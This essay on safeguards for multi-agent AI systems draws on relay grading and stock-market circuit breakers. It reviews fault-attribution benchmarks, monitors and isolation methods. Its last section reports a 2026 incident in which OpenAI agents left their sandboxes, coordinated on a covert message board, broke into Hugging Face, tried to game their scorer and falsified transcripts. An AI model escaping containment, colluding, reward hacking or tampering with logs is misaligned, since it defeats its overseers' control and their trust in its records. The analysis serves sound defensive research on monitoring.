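Experts need hours to label natural failures, so newer benchmarks plant errors instead. *ReCast* (2026) describes the largest, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its makers took runs that had succeeded, injected an error at one step, and kept only the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution in the benchmark's single-agent runs is now "nearly saturated", and therefore uses only team runs, 1,750 in total.

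Xu and Gao give a reason to distrust high scores on such benchmarks. They built a classifier that scores each step from its words alone, so it cannot check one step against another. On two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it found the planted error in 100% of 311 runs of the first and 95% of 3,276 runs of the second. GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found it in 59% of the first set. The classifier must have detected traces left by planting the errors, since a step that mentions the missing book looks fine by itself.

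In the first system, planting the error also stopped the log from recording the agent's reasoning after that point, so always picking the last step with recorded reasoning as the faulty one was right 99.7% of the time. Small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these logs scored between 99.7% and 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9.

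A local signal for errors, something like a fault current, therefore does exist in some benchmarks, but largely because researchers put it there.

Some scoring methods can also make a general shutdown look almost as good as a selective safeguard. In the benchmark Aegis, several agents in a conversation may be at fault. On a score that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 reached 50.0% and a rule that blames every agent reached 49.2%. Blaming every agent is like opening the substation breaker for every fault. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named all the faulty agents and no others, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule 1.5%. The stricter score is the relevant one for a trip meant to be selective.

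### Telling the judge who talks to whom

Protection engineers need a diagram of the network to set a relay. Liu and colleagues tested whether a similar diagram helps a language model diagnose a failed team of agents. They used 851 logs from three frameworks. Each log is labeled from a list of 14 types of failure, such as ignoring another agent's input or ending without checking the result. They gave the model the team's topology, how often each type of failure occurs in that topology, and a short description of the topology's typical problems.

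They scored the diagnoses with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each of the 14 failure types, it combines the share of the model's reports that were correct with the share of real cases the model reported, then averages the 14 results.

| Judge | Log only | With the true topology | With topology recovered from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small GPT model | 0.173 | 0.350 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 | |

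Supplying the topology doubled the small model's score but barely helped the larger one, GPT-5.4, perhaps because it could already infer the team's structure from the log. The recovery step identified the topology correctly in 94% of these logs, and in 76% of logs from a controlled set where the frameworks' characteristic wording could not reveal it.

These scores cannot be compared with the percentages for Who&When, because the judge names a type of failure, not an agent. A diagnosis of "ignored input" narrows the search to the handovers between agents, but isolating the fault requires knowing which agent to disconnect. Each framework in the 851 logs uses only one topology, so part of the benefit may come from recognising a framework's usual mistakes. On a separate set with planted faults, the small model gained much less than before, from 0.304 to 0.321, while GPT-5.4 gained slightly more,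 from 0.320 to 0.356.

### Tripping on a guess in a team of five

Suppose one agent in a team of five acts on a false premise, and the platform pauses whichever agent a judge names. If the judge is right half the time, half of the pauses stop the faulty agent and leave four healthy ones working. The other half stop a healthy agent and leave the faulty one working with three healthy agents.

Pausing the wrong agent loses healthy work and leaves the fault in place, which is worse than a non-selective trip on a radial feeder. If relay A trips for a fault beyond C, customers lose power unnecessarily, but the trip clears the fault.

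The platform could try again, but the error can spread in the meantime. In the fully linked team from the theory section, where the error has a 40% chance of passing along each link per round, the faulty agent still has three healthy neighbours after a wrong trip. The chance that at least one of them picks up the error in the next round is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A second trip that correctly isolates the original agent would then usually leave the error in another agent.

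Halting all five agents always stops the error, at the cost of four healthy agents' work. Whether that is better than a guess depends on how much harm a running fault does. Let p be the judge's accuracy and let a fault that keeps running cost C times the work of one healthy agent. A single trip then costs (1 − p) × (1 + C) on average, and halting everyone costs 4. The two are equal when

C = 4 / (1 − p) − 1

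If the judge is right half the time, halting every agent is better than halting only the one it blames once a running fault does more harm than losing 7 agents' work. That threshold rises to 11 agents' work if the judge is right two times in three, as the best recent model is on short logs, and to about 21 if it is right 82% of the time, as that model is on long logs. Halting only the blamed agent is therefore acceptable for a team that drafts reports, but probably not for one that can delete a customer's database.

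### Live signals

The calculation assumes someone already knows a fault exists. The logs in Who&When all come from failed runs, and the judge reads them afterwards. A relay has to act while the fault is happening, and it must also stay closed when nothing is wrong, which is far more common.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what an auditor can conclude before, during and after a run. In the live test, methods read the logs of 376 coding runs and 660 runs from the tau-bench benchmark as the logs grew, and estimated whether each run would fail. They were scored by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher risk score to a run that fails than to one that succeeds, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four stages of a run, the methods scored between 0.53 and 0.82 on the coding runs and between 0.54 and 0.65 on tau-bench. The best scores on complete logs were only a little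 higher, at 0.85 and 0.67. On tau-bench in particular, waiting for the complete log would not have produced a dependable alarm.

When faults are rare, most of a weak monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs develop a fault, and a monitor catches half of them while raising a false alarm in 5% of healthy runs. It raises 25 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are false. If every alarm leads to a trip, and a judge names the right agent in two of three real cases, about 17 of the 73 trips are selective. These rates are invented. Benchmarks that contain only failed runs cannot measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. An overcurrent relay avoids such alarms because its pickup is set above the largest normal load.

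One benchmark, AFTraj, does test whether a method can locate a mistake while the log is still growing. The method reads each new turn and reports whether a mistake has occurred and where, and only its first alarm counts. Xu and Gao tested several methods on the benchmark's 163 failures, of which 108 were planted and 55 arose naturally. The table shows how often the first alarm identified the right turn.

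| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that reads only the current turn | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Probe on a model's activations | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The classifier and the probe are the cheapest and fastest to run, so they would make the best relays, but they did worst on natural errors. Some of the gap may come from the type of task, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural ones came from other work. The language models did better on natural errors, scoring a little over half. The score does not measure how many turns passed between a mistake and the alarm, which determines how far the error has spread.

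Reading a growing log also takes a lot of computation. In Zhang and colleagues' test on long logs, judging one step at a time used about 88,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for reading the log once, because the judge rereads everything so far at each step. If all steps are equally long, judging a 10-step log this way means reading 55 steps' worth of text, and a 50-step log means 1,275. Software can reuse some of this work, but a monitor that has to check across steps will still slow down as the run goes on, whereas a relay's measurement time stays the same.

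### Isolating part of a team

Isolating a faulty agent requires something to disconnect, even when the agent has been identified perfectly. Researchers have tried cutting an agent's links, limiting its permissions and holding its messages. Each method substitutes for something different that relay grading assumes is already in place.

*G-Safeguard* (2025) treats the team as a graph. A neural network learns from the messages between agents to recognise which ones an attack has reached, and the safeguard then cuts those agents' links. The aim is to use a pattern across the whole team in place of the missing local signal. The researchers tested it against attacks on agents' prompts, tools and memory, in teams arranged as chains, trees, stars and random graphs, and on five models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They report that it transfers to larger teams without retraining, which would matter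 for growing populations.

A safeguard that learns from attacks may cut links well during an attack but do little about an honest mistake, such as an agent misreading a table. An attacker's text has to steer the victim, and it often leaves recognisable traces. Xia and colleagues took two methods that other researchers had built to trace malicious documents and tested them on ordinary team failures. The methods identified the right agent in 29 to 33% of short logs, compared with 69% for AgentLocate.

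The disruption from cutting links depends on the topology. In a fully linked team of five, the other four agents can still reach each other. In a chain of five, isolating one agent also cuts off every agent after it from the work before it, which affects two more agents on average. Zhou and colleagues' sequential teams completed only about 3% of their tasks under damaged communication, which shows how disruptive such a gap can be. Isolating an agent therefore disrupts a fully linked team least, but the error also spreads fastest there.

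Limits on permissions and credentials set protection zones around resources instead of agents. An agent might hold a key to one folder or one account, and the platform refuses any request outside it. This restores a signal that a device at the boundary can measure by itself, namely whether a request is permitted. The limits also keep part of the network as it was when it was studied. But the signal appears only if the fault causes a forbidden request. An agent that pays the wrong supplier uses the same credential it would use to pay the right one, much as a high-impedance fault draws no more current than a normal load.

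If the limits are too tight, the platform refuses legitimate requests, and if they are too loose, they do little to contain a fault. Zhao and colleagues tested whether software can tell from a team's configuration which permissions are unnecessary. They used 1,187 configurations and scored each method with F1, the measure that Liu and colleagues averaged over failure types. Flagging every permission as unnecessary scored 0.60, a set of simple rules 0.65 and a language model 0.70. People would still have to decide most zones by hand.

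Zhan and colleagues' Airlock saved most of the healthy work at risk, but the experimenters gave it the location of each fault. If its alerts had identified the right agent in only two of three cases, tracing would have started from the wrong agent in about 14 of the 42 runs. In those runs, Airlock would have stopped healthy agents that had read a sound output, while the faulty output continued to spread.

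A broker is a program through which all messages must pass. It can restrict agents to the approved links, and it gives a monitor a fixed place to measure. The claim checker that Xie and colleagues tested worked in this position, and tasks took about four to five times as long with it. A broker can also hold messages to give a detector time to finish, but this delays healthy messages too. Holding each message for 30 seconds adds five minutes to a task with ten handovers.

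Some proposals have not been tested. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents should trade in a market separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. The market would have an enforceable boundary, and its operator would know which agents were inside and what rules applied. But the market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and every channel that lets value out can also let a failure out. They call this the leakage problem, and say that researchers would have to build and evaluate several market designs, starting with narrow uses, to find a workable balance. Until then, nobody can estimate how much work by healthy agents the boundary would prevent.

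Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues tested their safeguards against an attacker who adapts to them, and the attacks listed for G-Safeguard do not include an adaptive one.

### Backup built on the same kind of model

A backup is useful if it works when the nearer safeguard fails. When American Electric Power installed relays that communicate over optical fibre, its engineers kept a backup that did not need the fibre. Designers of agent safeguards often use a second language model to check the first, and may hope that it will notice what the first one missed.

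Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They compared 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 on another. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, which excludes agreement due to both answering correctly.

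| Leaderboard | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 33% | 60% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models of similar size or with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Buying a backup from another supplier therefore helps less than one might expect, and choosing the most accurate model from each supplier makes the backup more likely to agree with the main model.

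Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. When an agent and its judge would both get a four-option question wrong, the judge would pass the agent's mistake one time in three if their errors were unrelated. At the agreement measured on Helm, it passes the mistake six times in ten.

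These figures come from multiple-choice questions rather than agent logs, so they do not measure how often two monitors would miss the same fault. Suppose a primary safeguard and its backup each miss 20% of faults. If they fail independently, 4 faults in 100 get past both. If the backup misses half of the faults that the primary missed, 10 get past. If both run on the same model with the same instructions, the number could approach 20, and the grading margin would mainly give the error more time to spread.

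AgentLocate includes a small test of whether mixing models helps. Xia and colleagues kept a Qwen model as the judge and varied the model behind its three evaluators. On short logs, evaluators running on the same Qwen model scored best, at 69%, while those running on Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o scored 52 to 62%. The test found no benefit from mixing models, but 42 logs are too few to show that it does harm.

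Combining methods that rely on different evidence looks more promising. In Xu and Gao's test on growing logs, GPT-4.1 and the word classifier each found 82 of the 163 errors, but only 36 in common. At least one of them found the error in 128 cases, or 79%. However, much of the classifier's contribution came from planted errors. The test also provided no way to tell which method was right when they disagreed. A platform that acted on either alarm would catch more faults but also pause more healthy agents.

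A permission limit is more practical to pair with a language model because it does not interpret the message. Even if a monitor accepts the same false claim as the agent it is watching, the platform will still refuse a payment above the agent's limit.

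## Populations that change, and that react to a trip point

Every safeguard on an agent needs a setting, such as the number of failed requests or the size of a payment that should stop the agent. Engineers can set a relay in advance because the network stays close to what they studied and a short circuit does not react to the setting. The experiments on agent teams hardly tested either condition, but stock markets provide evidence on both. Many exchanges halt all trading when prices fall by a published amount, a rule called a circuit breaker, and traders can act on that amount before the halt.

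### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a short-lived market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after steep falls in share prices the year before. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the rule, which was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 major stocks listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index fell 5% below the previous day's close, trading paused for 15 minutes. If it fell 7%, the market closed for the day.

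On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit both triggers. After the pause at the first trigger, it fell to the second in seven minutes. On 7 January it hit both again, and the trading session lasted 30 minutes. The authorities suspended the rule indefinitely that day.

The two triggers resemble graded relays, although both stopped the whole market and differed only in how long they stopped it. The closure was a backup for days when the milder pause failed to calm the market, and it tripped both times. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts did not stabilise the market. Prices might have fallen by 7% on those days without any rule, but many critics suspected that the rule itself had pulled them down. Economists call this the magnet effect, in which prices move toward a threshold because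 traders hurry to act before the halt.

### How a threshold can attract the price

Chen and colleagues built a model to find out whether this can happen when every trader behaves sensibly. Two groups of investors trade one stock, which pays a single dividend at the end of the day, and they disagree about its size. The optimists hold more of the stock and borrow from the pessimists to pay for it. Without a circuit breaker, the price is the average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

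In an invented example of what a circuit breaker changes, a stock opens at 100 and the market closes for the day if the price reaches 93. After bad news, the optimists value the stock at 97 and the pessimists at 93. If the optimists own three quarters of the wealth, the price without a circuit breaker would be 96.

Once the market closes, the optimists can no longer sell stock if more bad news arrives, and a poor dividend might leave them unable to repay their loans. They therefore have to repay all their loans before the closure by selling stock to the pessimists, who will pay no more than 93. The closing price reflects only the pessimists' valuation, however small their share of the wealth.

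The optimists can foresee this, so they start selling earlier and sell more as the price nears the threshold. Their selling lowers the price and makes it more volatile, and both changes make a halt more likely. In the example, news that justified a 4% fall leads to a 7% fall and a closed market.

The pull depends on how far the price is from the threshold. When the price is far away, the circuit breaker barely changes the chance of a halt. The difference generally grows as the price approaches, then disappears right beside the threshold, where a halt is almost certain either way. In the model, the circuit breaker also increases volatility more when there are fewer pessimists. If they owned half the wealth in the example, the price without a circuit breaker would be 95, and the closure would lower it by two more points instead of three.

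Chen and colleagues conclude that a regulator who relies on records from a period without a circuit breaker may set the threshold too tight. The traders in those records had no halt to anticipate, so the records make a halt look rarer than it will be.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the paper, adds a test on real prices. The data are trades in futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies between 2013 and 2020, according to Vereckey's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. The researchers measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market approached a threshold, trading volume rose, large downward moves became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. This matches the model, although it is hard to separate the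 effect of a threshold from the turmoil that comes with any large fall.

### The American halts of March 2020

The United States has had a market-wide circuit breaker since 1988. Its current form pauses trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, pauses it again at 13%, and closes the market for the day at 20%. As the coronavirus pandemic spread, the index reached the first trigger four times in ten days (*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group*, 2021).

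| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On all four days the index kept falling after the halt and turned at a different level each time, always short of 13%. On 11 March it fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching the first trigger. The group took this to mean that the thresholds had little influence on where the market settled. It drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which the market has never reached.

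This argument is stronger for the 13% trigger than for the 7% one. If a threshold speeds up the price's fall towards it, this happens before the halt, so a further fall afterwards is not evidence against the effect. The group consisted of the exchanges that operate the halts, advised by large trading firms, and was judging its members' own rules.

Other studies of the same month disagree. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, reported that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, which it considers inconsistent with a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility immediately after the market reopened, but also more trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold.

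Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020 and found that returns accelerated markedly before the limits, while trading volume fell in most cases. This suggests that some of the dispute is about what traders do near a threshold. A price can drop quickly because sellers rush in or because buyers stay away, and a test for only a rush of selling would miss the second case.

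### What could reconcile China and the United States

The most useful comparison may be with an earlier American trading halt, on 27 October 1997, when the circuit breaker tripped for the first time. Its two triggers were close together, and the second ended trading for the day.

| | United States, 1997 | China, 2016 | United States, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trigger | 4.5% | 5% | 7% |
| Trigger that closed the market for the day | about 7% | 7% | 20% |
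| Time from reopening to that closure | 24 minutes | 7 minutes on 4 January | never reached |

In 1997 the second trigger prescribed a one-hour halt, but the market reached it at 3:30 p.m., too late to reopen that day. The MWCB Working Group reports a widespread view that the low triggers, the small gap between them and the prospect of closure may have added to the selling after the first halt. The Chinese rule had the same features. In 2020 a trader who failed to sell before the 7% trigger risked a 15-minute wait, and the market would close for the day only after falling another 13 percentage points. In the model, the fear of being unable to trade for the rest of the day drives the early selling, so a short pause with a distant closure should produce much less of it.

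China's market is also more volatile than the American one, according to Chen, who told Vereckey that it needed a wider threshold but received a tighter one. An ordinary bad day could therefore bring the index close to the trigger. In March 2020, American traders had little time to act before three of the four halts, which came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second. Much of the anticipation may have taken place overnight in the futures market, which had already hit its own 5% limit on those three mornings. Individual investors dominate trading in China, as Wang, Kim and colleagues note, while large firms provided much of the trading when the American market reopened.

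None of these explanations has been tested separately, because two trading days in China and four in the United States are too few to distinguish the effects of gap size, halt length and trader type.

The American halts also show what happens to selectivity when everything is hit at once. A separate rule pauses trading in a single stock whose price moves too far, so it covers a much smaller zone than the market-wide halt. This rule had paused only three of the 500 stocks in the index before the market-wide halt on 9 March, none before the halts on 12 and 16 March, and one before the halt on 18 March. The pandemic was pulling down almost every company together, so there was no faulty stock to isolate, and the wide safeguard acted before nearly all the narrow ones. Agents that share a model could also fail together, with the same result.

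### Triggers that go out of date

The American rule also shows how a setting can become unsuitable even if nobody changes it. In 1988 the exchanges set the first trigger at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which was then 12%. By January 1997 the index had roughly tripled, and 250 points was less than 4%. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, or about 5.4%. When the market reached it nine months later, the index had risen further, so 350 points was only 4.54%. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, found that the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945 and saw little evidence that the market had needed a halt.

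The exchanges then set the triggers as percentages, the first at 10%, and converted them into points every quarter. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, not enough to cause a market-wide halt, and rebounded within minutes, while some shares traded for as little as one cent. In 2012 the exchanges lowered the triggers to their present levels and began recalculating them daily.

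Daily recalculation works because the exchanges know that the index level changes while the percentage stays the same, so a computer can convert the percentage into a new trip level. A relay that switches between stored groups of settings adapts in a similar way. AI agents have no such simple conversion, because replacing the model behind a group of agents can change how the whole group behaves.

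### A tipping point that depends on the model

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured this in groups of agents that had to agree on a name. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last few games but did not know that it belonged to a population. Groups of 24 agents settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 also settled on one.

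The researchers then tried to overturn an established letter. They added agents that always played the other of two letters and looked for the smallest number that would make the whole population switch. With fewer of these agents, the population settled into a mixed state. The result depended on the letter, because each population had a stronger convention, which it tended to choose when it started with no convention, and a weaker one.

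| Model | Population | Agents needed to overturn the stronger convention | Agents needed to overturn the weaker convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Llama-3.1 agents abandoned the weaker convention without outside pressure, even when every agent remembered only that convention. Experiments with people in a similar game support a tipping point of about 25%, which would be a poor guide to most rows of this table.

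Suppose a platform pauses a group as soon as four of its 24 agents use a wrong convention. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pause comes one agent before the whole group would change. With Llama-3.1 and a strong convention, it comes six agents early, so it would often stop a group in no danger. With Llama-3.1 and a weak convention, the change needs no committed agents, so a safeguard that waits for a committed minority could miss the start of the change. The right setting therefore depends on the model, even if the agents' task and instructions stay the same.

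The comparison between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 is the closest to an ordinary model update, but their experimental setups also differed. The Llama-3 population was twice as large, its agents remembered three games instead of five, and the researchers ran three trials instead of ten. The other three models had the same population size and memory as one another, yet their tipping points still range from 5 to 16 agents for the stronger convention.

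A platform that approves a new model after testing a single agent could miss a change in how the group behaves. A Llama-3.1 agent with no history chose the stronger of the two letters 50.8% of the time, yet all 40 populations of such agents settled on that letter. The bias appeared only after agents had played each other a few times, because their reactions to the same history were not symmetric.

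Critics have argued that results of this kind cannot be told apart from models repeating what their training data contains about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the original findings but agrees that more work is needed. The original researchers had also repeated the experiment with random strings in place of letters and with differently worded instructions, and populations still favoured one option. The dispute matters little for a safeguard, because if a population tips at five agents, the platform has to set its limit accordingly, whether the cause is reasoning or recall.

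A letter game is far from real work, and the agents met at random instead of through a fixed network. All four models are also old. But the finding agrees in direction with the fault-injection tests of Jia and colleagues, in which changing the model sharply changed how well the same team handled faults.

### Adapting without hostility

In the model of Chen and colleagues, optimists sell early to avoid being trapped by the circuit breaker, though each would prefer the market to stay open. Because nobody in the model wants to defeat the breaker, this selling is an adaptive disturbance rather than an adversarial one, but it is enough to trigger a halt that the news alone would not have caused. Ashery and colleagues call the minority agents in the letter game adversarial, but those agents only repeated one letter and reacted to nothing.

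The distinction matters because designers often exclude attackers from what a safeguard has to withstand. Airlock, for example, excludes agents that adaptively evade its controls, which also rules out honest agents that plan around a limit they know about.

Such planning can defeat grading in two ways. The first is a rush towards a shared limit. Suppose a platform freezes all payments for the rest of the day once they total $100,000. Twenty agents each plan to pay $4,000, which makes $80,000, and one of them pays another $10,000 by mistake. The total of $90,000 leaves time for a narrower safeguard to find the faulty agent. But if the others know the rule and see the total rising, they have a reason to pay tomorrow's bills today. If just three of them do, the total reaches $102,000. The platform then makes a non-selective trip, freezing everyone's payments because healthy agents reacted to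 the limit.

The other way is to stay just under a limit that applies to one agent. An agent that knows the platform will pause it after five failed requests has a reason to stop after four and try something else. People with a spending limit do the same, and this need not be deceptive. But the fault then continues below the level the nearest safeguard can detect, until it grows large enough to trip a wider one.

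Language-model agents readily change course after a penalty. In the letter game, an agent whose first choice matched its partner's repeated it 99.4% of the time, and one whose first choice didn't match switched 97.3% of the time. The game had no safeguard, but if agents treat a refused request like a lost round, they will look for another route even if no one told them to evade the safeguard.

A known grading margin has the same weakness. The relays on a feeder can wait because the fault does not react to the delay. In a market, the pause also warns traders that a wider halt may follow, and Chinese traders had 15 minutes to decide what to do when trading reopened.

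### Hidden, random and re-studied limits

If a limit is secret, participants have no exact point to rush towards or stay under, but they can gradually narrow down where it is. Each trip gives them an upper bound, and each day without a trip gives them a lower bound. Healthy agents cannot plan around a limit they do not know, so they run into it at bad moments. Secrecy also makes it harder for separate organisations to grade their safeguards against each other, and the companies involved in the 2003 blackout had already failed to share their design assumptions.

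Market participants highly value transparency. Some members of the task force that preceded the MWCB Working Group had doubted whether halts so soon after the opening made sense, but after several halts they came to appreciate the rule's transparency, certainty and simplicity. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) found that breaking news was associated with systematic departures from fundamental value in S&P 500 futures, mostly overshooting. They argue that regulators must weigh the appeal of transparent rules against the adverse incentives those rules create.

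A random limit cannot wear out in the same way, because the platform draws a new one each day. But randomness can disrupt the grading between limits. If China had drawn both triggers at random each morning, anywhere within 1.5 points of 5% and 7%, the closure would have come before the pause on one morning in 18. The two averages would have had to be at least three points apart to rule this out. Random delays can disrupt grading too. If each of two relays varied its delay by up to 0.1 seconds either way, the variation could use up 0.2 seconds of a 0.3-second margin. Randomness also makes trips harder to explain, since the same conduct can be acceptable one day and stop an agent the next.

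Another reply is to base the trip on a different measurement. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* models a halt that depends on volatility instead of price and finds that this weakens the magnet effect. Chen similarly recommends that regulators look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. He saw no obvious signs of this before the halts of March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them. Power engineers made the same change when they went from measuring the size of a current to taking measurements that locate the fault. For agents, the comparable step is to limit the harm an action can do, for example by capping the total money an agent can move, because an agent that stays under the cap also limits the damage.

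The remaining option is to repeat the study, which may be unavoidable when a model is updated. A platform can delay this by fixing the exact version of a model, as Ashery and colleagues did with a dated version of Claude, but it then goes without any improvements in later versions until it has repeated the tests. Even a toy task takes many decisions to test. A single run with 24 agents, each making one decision in each of 30 rounds, takes 720. Testing five minority sizes against two conventions, with ten runs per combination, takes 72,000.

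The number would be far larger for agents that write code or negotiate contracts, and the answer might still be out of date. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, show that a badly calibrated circuit breaker can itself cause a run, and they note that it is often unclear how to set the threshold. A platform has to study its agents with the limit in force, because they react to it. If the study leads to a different limit, the agents may change their behaviour again, and the platform has to repeat the study until both the limit and the behaviour stop changing.

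## The 2026 agent incidents at AI laboratories

In the summer of 2026, separate OpenAI agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other began to communicate, worked together for days and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This case is much closer to what designers of agent safeguards worry about than stock markets or the letter game. None of the four conditions for relay grading held. OpenAI's responses ranged from stopping single runs to pausing much of its research.

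Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details. METR states that, apart from the removals it marks, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

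### From a note in May to an attack in July

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. The agents still needed software packages, which they got from a shared internal service. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in that service, asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given them access to the service for ordinary use, so they did not have to break anything to do this.

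By 26 May some agents were reaching the internet through the service, partly by using the notes. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the service, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that its agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

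Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it failed. On 5 July responders discovered the administrator-level intrusion, took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running the next day. The rebuild cleared the agents' notes as a side effect, according to a separate OpenAI post. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board mattered, or even that it existed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had set up a new channel in the rebuilt service.

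According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they were looking for another way to get the automatic scorer to pass them. On 11 July one agent gained access to data on Hugging Face's servers. Others joined in, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack in all, and participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% of the 533 active there at its height.

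Around 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to begin stopping the active runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files their own agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

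### A network that nobody had drawn

OpenAI's diagrams showed no links between these agents. Each run was its own protection zone, so λ, the number that governs whether an error persists, should have been 0. The message board connected every agent that found it to all the others that had. If 1,200 agents can all read and write on one board, λ can be as high as 1,199. The real value was lower, since no agent read everything, but it was still far above 0.

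The agents had no stable upstream or downstream order either. For a time one agent acted as a hub and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The recipients passed parts of the work on, and in a random sample of 30 runs METR found 9 that had received work originating with this hub. The hub had taken over the role from the agent that started the board, which handed over its notes because the newcomer had much more of its computing budget left. By 11 July, the hub of 9 July was a minor participant and other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face, so a safeguard that watched only that hub would have missed the agents coordinating the attack.

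By early morning on 12 July, the day of the mass exit, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and traffic about Hugging Face fell sharply. But according to OpenAI's timeline, some of the most serious events came on 13 July, when the remaining agents copied Hugging Face source code and regained administrator control of OpenAI's shared service. Traffic may also have fallen because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. The exit is therefore weak evidence that removing coordinators would contain such a group.

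Agents also worked through systems outside OpenAI, namely Hugging Face accounts, a customer's system at a cloud provider and a storage account on a third service. OpenAI could not disconnect any of these at their source, so Hugging Face had to close its own systems and ask the cloud provider to close the customer's system.

New batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July also joined the board, and some agents passed files through other channels. OpenAI found that the research model behind most of the attack had gone through training while the first message board existed, and that this training had sometimes rewarded using improvised channels. Wiping that board on 6 July removed the messages, but the model still tended to look for places to leave them.

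### Locating the fault

Scanning of the internal network set off an alarm on 27 June, an outage set off another on 5 July, and unusual use of accounts set off a third on 19 July. Each alarm identified a machine or a service, not the agents whose behaviour had to change. The outage was the closest equivalent to a fault current because it was too large to miss, but it came 53 days after the first request for a file.

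A short circuit also cannot tamper with a relay's measurements, but agents could interfere with the records of their own behaviour. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which log each agent's reasoning and actions. In at least 96 of them, roughly 7%, agents had falsified the log so that it no longer matched what they had done. All the falsifications METR found were small trials and easy to spot. METR thinks extensive tampering would probably have left intermediate attempts behind, but it cannot rule out that it missed some.

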